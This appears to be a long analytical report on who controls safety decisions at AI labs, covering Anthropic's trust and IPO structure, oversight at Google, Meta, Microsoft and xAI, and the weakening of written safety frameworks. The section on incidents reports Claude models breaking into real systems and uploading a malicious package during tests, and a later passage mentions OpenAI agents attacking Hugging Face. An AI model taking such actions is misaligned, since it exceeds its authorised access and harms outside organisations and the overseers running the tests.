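If the founders want to release a model that the trust thinks is too dangerous, the trustees can't block the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. If so, it would normally have to do so through the directors it elects.

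With a full board, those four directors can outvote the other three, but only if they all agree. They don't have to follow the trust's wishes, because directors owe their duties to the company. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting the delay, all four would support it only 66 per cent of the time.

The trust could then remove the director who had voted the other way and elect another. But a release decision may take days, and the trust has been slow to fill seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was still vacant on 7 October 2026, more than four months after the previous director resigned. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have won a vote that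 split along those lines.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust might not have final control even with four loyal directors. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a month before the filing that the employees' shares would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had to threaten to resign to defeat the board. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, which should make such a fight more orderly but could also make it easier for them to win.

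In a dispute with the founders, the trust would probably win at first if its directors stuck together, but the founders could still win later if the staff backed them. The staff might support the trust if the trustees could show them a frightening test result, but would have less reason to if the trustees cited a vague concern while a delay was reducing the value of everyone's shares.

### The trust against investors

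Outside investors can't remove the trust's directors, and they can't elect the other three over the founders' objections. If investors wanted a faster release and the founders stayed neutral, the trust's directors could refuse.

Investors could still sell their shares or decline to buy more, but that threat is weaker than it was before the offering. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Together, these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in computing and lease payments due within twelve months. Anthropic could survive a year of unhappy shareholders, but several years would be harder because its total commitments are about $900 billion.

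Suppliers who also invest in Anthropic can put more precise pressure on it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If delaying a model for safety reasons made Anthropic miss such a target, it could lose both sales and the funding it needed to get through the delay. This could happen even if Google had no vote and no opinion on whether the model was safe.

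Zinner reports that Google also bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the offering, which reduced the amount Anthropic could still request from Google to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Neither purchase gives the buyer control of the board, but both companies now stand to gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price as well as from what Anthropic pays them.

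Investors could also win indirectly. A falling share price hurts the founders and employees, who are the people able to overrule the trust.

### The founders against investors

The founders would win almost any ordinary vote. Even with every Class A share against them, they would have 50.1 per cent of the vote. They also own many of the Class A shares, and Rijo notes that Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities.

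The founders can lose control by disagreeing. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 70 per cent of Class A votes support a resolution that divides the founders, 70 per cent of the special share's votes also support it, and it passes. Outside investors therefore matter most when the founders are divided, perhaps over whether to slow down.

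The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board elected each year. The trust would still elect the majority. Its power could therefore grow, as Mowshowitz also concludes, but the founders will probably be in charge when the company makes its next important safety decisions.

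### Who decides on a contested release?

The prospectus doesn't clearly settle who decides whether Anthropic releases a dangerous but valuable model, as Frazier's remark about the board suggested. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing does show who can pause a release. Both views can be right if an executive can order a pause but nobody has established what happens when the chief executive wants to lift it.

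Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework in force until February 2026, when version 3 replaced it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a model that had reached a new danger threshold. They had to share that decision, and the evidence behind it, with the board and the trust before acting, but the trust had no right to block it.

The board has since set up a safety and risk committee. KSL named its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. According to loops, the trust elected both, so the founders' own directors don't sit on the committee. Narasimhan should also be familiar with holding back a product until trials are finished. Unless the committee can halt a release itself, as OpenAI's can, it would have to persuade the full board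 to do so.

Other parts of Anthropic's governance are less independent. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is the company's president, chairs its board, and is the chief executive's sister.

Sharma suggests that investors test whether executives would still have the authority to pause a release if the company missed a revenue target. This is also a good question for the public, because an executive who can pause a model when sales are ahead of forecast may find it harder to do so in a bad quarter.

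### A majority that lasted five weeks

The trust took a long time to gain the influence Anthropic had planned for it. Under the plan described in the Harvard article, the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. It elected its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, and Liddell joined in February 2026. When Narasimhan joined on 14 April, the trust's directors became a majority.

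Kreps resigned on 22 May, a little over five weeks later. According to loops, who urged the trust to fill the seat, he presumably had a conflict of interest. The trust lost its majority because it delayed finding a replacement, without anyone overruling it. By contrast, a bank that leaves a risk post empty can expect an examiner to ask about it.

The trust is not known to have removed a director or blocked a release, and there is no public account of its directors outvoting the founders. It may have influenced decisions in private. It has a right to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and executives might drop a plan they expect the trustees to resist. Anthropic says the trust also advises its board and leaders on reducing AI's risks. Good advice depends on accurate information, though, and METR judged in November that one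 of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Secrecy makes the trust's record harder to assess. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public as of early October, so outsiders couldn't rule out that the trust had promised to choose directors in a particular way. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows labs' safety practices, had already complained that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

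### The ice cream precedent

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, warn that mission guardians whom investors did not appoint may do too much as well as too little. Critics of such arrangements usually worry that the guardians will be too timid. These guardians are hard to motivate because nobody can measure how much they have benefited humanity and pay them accordingly, and they are hard to correct because they answer only to themselves.

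Fried and Reiter found only three companies where such guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Foundations control other large companies too, but with milder conflict. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has no outside investors to override. The drug company Novo Nordisk has outside investors, but their aims are close to those of the foundation that controls it.

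When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. The directors chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and for about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts of Unilever and several lawsuits followed. Seven US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The directors had wanted to end sales in Israel and the territories it controls, but their decision led Unilever in 2022 to give the Israeli company everything it needed to continue those sales permanently.

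Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also defeated their own purpose. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the board nearly destroyed the company and lost several of its most safety-minded researchers, some of whom went on to start potential rivals.

The danger is real, but two cases can't show how common it is. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for two decades before it failed. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but share prices move for many reasons over several years. An outside review attributed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to a breakdown in trust, so the dismissal is a doubtful example of directors sacrificing profit for safety. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

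Ben & Jerry's may also be a poor guide to decisions about releasing AI models. Unilever could undo the directors' decision by letting the ice cream stay on sale. If a lab's directors delay a dangerous model for six weeks so that engineers can fix it, nobody can undo the delay, even if the directors later lose their seats. The delay could still fail if a rival released something equally dangerous in the meantime. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that companies without guardians will rush to take the business that a guarded company gives up, and Gan's model of racing labs supports this concern.

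### What became of the kill switch?

Before the public offering, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss the trustees. Anthropic called this power a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". They think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them are less likely to do anything ruinous, though Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the threat also discourages brave decisions.

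The power to override the trust seems to have survived the offering, but different people now hold it. On Mowshowitz's reading, they are the founders and employees. Anthropic's prospectus says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, which leaves room for exceptions. According to KSL, the company has also planned for what happens if the trust's special share goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility".

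Outside investors could hardly force an override alone. If it requires a majority of general votes, they can't reach one, because all Class A shares together have at most 49.9 per cent. They would need the founders either to join them or to be so divided that the founders' special share followed the Class A vote. Even then, other conditions may apply, since Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as needing substantial agreement among several parties.

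This makes Fried and Reiter's advice to investors less reassuring than it was in May. Someone who bought Class A stock in November has no kill switch of her own, so if the trust's directors cancelled a profitable model for a poor reason, she would need the founders and employees to object too.

It also changes the worry that the trust is too weak. AI Lab Watch feared that stockholders could remove a trust that reduced their profits. Outside stockholders now have less power to do that, but the founders, whom the trust may most need to restrain, have more. If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trust's directors considered unsafe, he and the other founders could ask employees to help overrule the trust, and a delay might reduce the value of those employees' own shares.

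The founders have spent years warning about AI's dangers, and many employees joined because they share that concern, so they might not use the power lightly. But a trust that depends on the founders' goodwill mainly protects the mission from people other than the founders. So far there is more evidence that the trust is too weak than too strong. A vacancy has left it without its majority, and there is no known case of it overreaching.

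### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic suffered consequences in February 2026 for holding to one of its principles. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set a deadline, and Amodei publicly rejected its terms the day before.

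President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors too. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

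The contract's full value was only about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. The designation was much more dangerous, because contractors who feared losing Pentagon work might have stopped using Claude altogether. The refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and the stand probably helped Anthropic recruit researchers who shared its concerns. Relations with the government later improved enough for Amodei to attend a White House meeting of AI executives in September.

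This is still stronger evidence of resistance than a delay to a product that wasn't ready. Anthropic knew that a powerful customer would punish it, and a rival was ready to take the work. But the dispute was about what a customer could do with a model already on sale, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back a new model while a competitor pulled ahead.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is also weak evidence about the trust. Amodei, the chief executive, announced it when the trust's directors didn't yet have a majority on the board and the founders' special share didn't exist. Anthropic's legal form allowed the refusal but didn't require it. Under a different chief executive, the company might have accepted the terms with the same board and charter.

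### When Claude broke into real systems

That summer, between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

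In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This was a candid conclusion for a company preparing to sell shares, though such a company also has legal reasons to disclose serious risks before investors learn of them elsewhere.

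A strong second line should catch this kind of mistake. Before a test begins, someone outside the team running it can check that the test environment has no connection to the internet. Directors can ask who makes that check and whether that person has the authority to stop a test, though they can't be expected to inspect network settings themselves.

Management also made the main decisions about how to respond. Amodei presented the pause in general releases and the six-week delay to pretraining as the company's own choices, and there is no public sign that the trust or the board's safety committee demanded them.

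Under Anthropic's present structure, the founders could just as easily have made the opposite choices. The law requires directors to weigh the public's interests, and the trust can replace four of them if they do it badly, but neither compels a delay. To get one, the trust would have to find a director willing to insist on it and keep that director in place long enough to make a difference.

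## How has safety oversight fared at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI?

No outside trust or foundation can overrule the executives of Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI when they want to release a model. Google has repeatedly promised independent oversight of its AI work and then kept the oversight inside the company. But it also held back a powerful model in 2026 while trailing its rivals, so a lab without an outside trust or foundation can also choose to delay a release.

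### What Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind, a London AI lab, negotiated protections before Google bought it in January 2014. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

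On paper, the ethics board would have had more power than OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust has today, because it would have controlled the technology itself. But that power would begin only once somebody decided that DeepMind had built AGI. Until then, Google could sell DeepMind's ordinary products without asking the board.

The public learned of the ethics board through a leak. The Guardian reported that DeepMind later confirmed the board existed but refused to say who was on it or whether it had ever met. So outsiders can't tell whether it ever objected to anything.

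DeepMind's managers spent years trying to get a separate legal structure for their most sensitive research. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told staff their work would instead be reviewed by an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives. DeepMind's bargaining position had been strongest before its sale to Google, because afterwards Google owned the lab and paid for its computers.

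Google had also tried outside advisers. In spring 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, then cancelled it just over a week later after critics objected to some of the members. The same month, it reportedly disbanded a panel that had reviewed DeepMind's health work since 2016 (Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*). The council collapsed over its membership, not because it had blocked a product, so this is poor evidence that Google gave in to commercial pressure, but it does show how easily a company can abolish a body that has no legal protection.

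### Who approves a Gemini model

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves the release of Google's models. The more senior AGI Futures Council includes board members of Alphabet, Google's parent, but only makes recommendations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists two more councils. One reviews projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams running them, and the other works on extreme risks from future systems.

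The forum can therefore block a release, but Google's description of it doesn't name any members. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Alphabet's board are above the forum. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is no more specific. If a model reaches a danger threshold, Google will release it only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The governance section is a single paragraph and doesn't identify that function. The newsletter frontierrisk called the section "thin" in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

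The framework also lets Google conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company already sells a similar one with weaker safeguards. A reviewer who objects to a launch can therefore be told that customers can already buy something just as dangerous elsewhere.

In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai and oversees both Gemini model development and the Gemini app (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*). Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and gave up day-to-day management. The change followed model delays and the departure of several prominent staff (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), but Constantin (2026) described competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back (*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*).

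The person responsible for getting Gemini models to market now also runs the division that approves them. A bank would have a similar problem if its risk managers reported to the head of trading. This overlap at Google probably isn't new, since Hassabis also ran the division whose forum approved its models.

### Holding back Gemini 4

Google was under pressure to release a new model in 2026. In May, Pichai said the next major model would arrive in June, but it never came out. Axios attributed the delay partly to poor morale at DeepMind, so the delay doesn't count as safety restraint. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported that Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI by September.

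On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity specialists, because hackers might misuse it. Other customers would have to wait for more testing, and paying subscribers would get access first (Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google had good reason to start selling the model at once, since it had gone almost a year without a new flagship model and said Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests.

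Google had other reasons for caution, though. The US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to some of its public models in June, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* noted. A careful launch may have reduced the risk of a similar order against Google. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found Argon disappointing, which Google denied. If the employees were right, a limited release also gave the company time to improve the product.

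Google's safety reporting has also improved. In 2025 it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs past page 90 and includes outside testing and loss of control.

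### Meta's automated reviews

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He can replace any director who opposes him, so nobody inside the company can block a release for long if he wants it to go ahead.

Meta's best-documented choice between speed and caution concerns how it reviews changes to its apps. Until 2025, human reviewers did nearly all the checks on whether a new feature for Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp might invade privacy or harm children. Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these checks, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

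Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and the fixes required before launch. The plan covered sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for "novel and complex issues" (TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*). Products in the European Union would go through a separate process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

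Automation could improve the reviews that matter most. Reviewers with 1,000 hours for 1,000 changes can spend an hour on each, but if software handles 900 of them, reviewers can spend ten hours on each of the other 100. This works only if the software picks out the riskiest 100. Suppose 50 of the changes are dangerous and the questionnaire identifies 80 per cent of them. The other ten would launch without human review.

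The product team supplies the answers, and it wants to launch. Meta could have people recheck a random sample of the automated approvals, including some that looked harmless. This would provide some of the protection that a bank gets from its second line.

### Microsoft and the test in India

Microsoft has an ordinary board, and no founder controls its votes. Under the safety framework it published in February 2025, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, can overrule them.

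Microsoft once shared some of its safety oversight with OpenAI through a joint Deployment Safety Board, set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board had reviewed several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022, before the joint board had cleared it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test (Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*). The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, but OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

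If the account is right, the joint board had authority only as long as both companies respected it. Microsoft had the model and a search engine to run it on, so it could start the test on its own. OpenAI could have complained, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Even if the test did no harm, a partner that skips one review without consequences has less reason to wait for the next.

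More recently, by contrast, Microsoft delayed a product because of a security flaw. In 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots so that people can search for things they have seen. Security researchers found that intruders could read the stored data. Microsoft withdrew the feature days before its planned June launch and released it to the public in April 2025 with stronger protections. The flaw endangered Microsoft's own customers, so the company also had a commercial reason to wait.

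### xAI gives up its public benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, legally committed to having a positive effect on society. This status required the company to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. In May 2024 xAI dropped the status without announcing it, state records show (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

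The status never gave anyone outside xAI the power to stop a release. Dropping it ended the annual assessment, which would have been useful less than two years later.

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network, X, began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January xAI limited the tool on X to paying subscribers. It announced a block on such edits of real people only on 14 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

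Testers could have found this fault before launch with a few requests. CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff before the scandal about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's safety team had recently left. If he did complain, a safety officer who asked for stricter filters would have been opposing the owner's stated wishes.

In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. Musk runs and controls SpaceX, so he still has the final say over what xAI releases. SpaceX's directors now oversee rockets and satellites as well as xAI, which leaves them less time to question how xAI tests its models.

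### Do labs with a mission guardian behave differently?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with a mission guardian, had the highest governance scores of these six labs in SaferAI's comparison. But a random ranking would put those two on top about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent before they rule out chance, a standard that no ranking of these six labs could meet. SaferAI also gives credit for published structures such as a board safety committee, so its scores partly measure whether a lab has a guardian rather than what difference the guardian makes.

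Counting accidents doesn't solve the problem, because a lab that watches its agents more closely will find more misbehaviour. If two labs each have 1,000 incidents, and one monitors 80 per cent of its activity and the other 10 per cent, the first will find about 800 and the second about 100. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of misbehaving agents in September 2026, according to an Axios report cited by Mills, but that doesn't by itself show that their guardians are useless.

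Researchers could compare individual releases, since there are more releases than labs. Suppose labs without a guardian delay 40 per cent of risky releases and labs with one delay 60 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 95 risky releases from each group. They would actually need more, because the same chief executive tends to make similar decisions. By May 2026, OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested only two delays.

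The labs also differ in other ways that affect how they behave. Google, Meta and Microsoft earn large profits from other businesses, so they can wait longer than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic sells mostly to companies, which might leave after a scandal like Grok's. As with banks and their risk officers, cautious founders may also be more likely to set up a guardian. Anthropic's most costly known stand, refusing the Pentagon's terms, came before the trust's directors had a majority on its board.

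DeepMind's history partly helps separate the effect of founders from that of governance structures. Its founders cared enough about safety to negotiate an ethics board before they sold the company, but they never got the independence they wanted. If Google DeepMind behaved as cautiously as Anthropic for years, that would suggest founders matter more than guardians. Google's decision to restrict Argon is one piece of evidence for that view, but Hassabis no longer ran the lab by then.

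Comparing one lab before and after a governance change would remove some of these differences. But xAI gave up its benefit status about six months after it began offering Grok to the public, so there is little earlier conduct to compare. OpenAI's foundation gained stronger powers in October 2025, but its models soon became much more dangerous, so a later delay might be due to that danger rather than the foundation's new powers.

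An event that affects several labs at once is the nearest thing to a fair test. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, every leading lab had reason to check whether its own agents could escape from a test. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic said its safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on. Both labs had a mission guardian, so that can't explain their different responses. It probably mattered more that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

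## Do written safety commitments survive competition?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all revised their safety frameworks at least once. Outsiders rarely see how a lab decides on a release, but they can compare versions of its framework. When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened, dropped or moved it about three times out of four. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if other labs did not, and named competition as a reason. The overall pattern doesn't prove that competition caused the changes.

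### What happened to 710 commitments

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 companies' frameworks. Only seven companies, the six labs and South Korea's Naver, had published more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including loose ones about what a company "may" do.

A commitment in the old version could stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, or move to another document. The new version could also add commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things:

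- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who has to act
- how binding it is
- what the company has to disclose
- what must happen as a result

An early version of Google DeepMind's safety commitments set a danger threshold for AI that sped up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. A later version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so people who read only the announcement wouldn't have known that it had removed the number.

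Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. If not, the change counts as silent on the strict standard. On the lenient standard, it counts as silent only if the account doesn't mention that kind of commitment at all. So if a company announces only that it has changed some procedural commitments, a change to one of them is silent on the strict standard but not on the lenient one.

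Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies published an account of eight of the 12 revisions. Those accounts omitted 64 per cent of the material changes by the strict standard and 30 per cent by the lenient one. They omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings (70 per cent against 52 per cent by the strict standard).

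| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 to 2 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to 3 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
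| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

Google DeepMind's latest revision, Meta's only revision and a small xAI revision in late 2025 each strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's revision, so a framework can cover more even as its existing commitments get weaker.

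By contrast, almost all the changes in OpenAI's revision weakened its commitments. The beta version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Version 2 leaves this to OpenAI's discretion, and the company's 12-item list of changes doesn't mention it. Microsoft's list had six items for 21 material changes.

xAI has never published an account of a revision. Stelling and colleagues, who scored two versions of its framework, found that between February and August 2025 the company had replaced several uses of "would" with looser wording. In August it promised only that it "may" give unredacted versions of its publications to outside testers or government agencies.

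### How far to trust the count

Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding, so a system made by Anthropic helped judge Anthropic's documents and those of its rivals. Zhu then checked the disputed cases, but no one else coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and put the share of weakenings at 77 and 78 per cent, compared with Zhu's 85 per cent for the same sample. The direction of the result therefore looks more reliable than its exact size.

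The measure of silence depends more on judgment. When rechecking, Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient figure but not the strict one. Companies also tend to describe changes by theme, so counting every commitment separately makes them look more secretive. When Zhu counted by section of the document instead, the strict figure fell from 64 to 49 per cent and the lenient one from 30 to 20 per cent.

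These figures count all commitments equally, so a promise to pause training has the same weight as a promise to keep a list. Like SaferAI's scores, they describe the text of the commitments rather than the labs' conduct.

Inexperience is another reason to expect more weakening than strengthening. Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had tried to follow them. A company that had promised too much would have weakened its promises as it gained experience, even without rivals.

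Experience doesn't explain as easily why weakenings are harder to spot. If the staff who write a list of changes were describing the main themes and overlooking the details, they should overlook strengthenings just as often. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone hid the weakenings, since the writers may be keener to describe the new measures they designed. Either way, someone who relied on the companies' own announcements would get too favourable a picture.

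### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks openly make a lab's safeguards depend on what other labs do. When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google can also take rivals' weaker safeguards into account when it decides whether a release adds much risk.

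Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses rivals differently, to define when the company must wait. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
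- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In that case Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since both promises require clear or strong evidence, the company is free to go ahead when it is uncertain.

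The argument for such clauses is that one lab stopping alone may not reduce the total risk. Suppose four labs each receive 1,000 requests a month for help with an attack. The careful lab blocks 99 per cent of them and the other three block 90 per cent, so 310 requests succeed. If the careful lab withdraws its model and the attackers move to the other labs, 400 succeed.

But 400 also succeed if the careful lab keeps its model on sale and weakens its safeguards to its rivals' level. So the argument supports staying in the market with strong safeguards, not weakening them to match a rival's. A lab might reply that strict filters also drive ordinary customers to a less careful lab. That would justify some loosening only if the lab could show that it was losing enough customers to raise the total risk.

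The argument is even weaker for dangers that arise inside a lab. If a model might escape during training, a lab that doesn't train it removes that particular danger, though rivals may speed up in response. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab that slowed down alone achieved 27 per cent of the benefit of a common rule.

If one lab loosens its safeguards because of a rival, the rival can cite that decision when it loosens its own. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would slow this process but wouldn't stop it, because OpenAI could keep loosening its safeguards as the rival's standards fell and still be slightly stricter.

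Anthropic has one internal check on arguments of this kind. If a comparison with other labs' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the supporting risk report. This gives the trust something close to a veto, which it otherwise lacks. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first, so they may in practice decide whether the comparison played a major role. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, whether or not the trust agrees.

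### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, set stricter safety levels for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Version 2 changed many details in 2024 but kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

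Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are now in the industry list, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Three things partly replaced the old promise:

- **Risk reports**, every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks.
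- **A safety roadmap**, with public goals that are "not hard commitments" but against which the company grades itself.
- **Outside review** of a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

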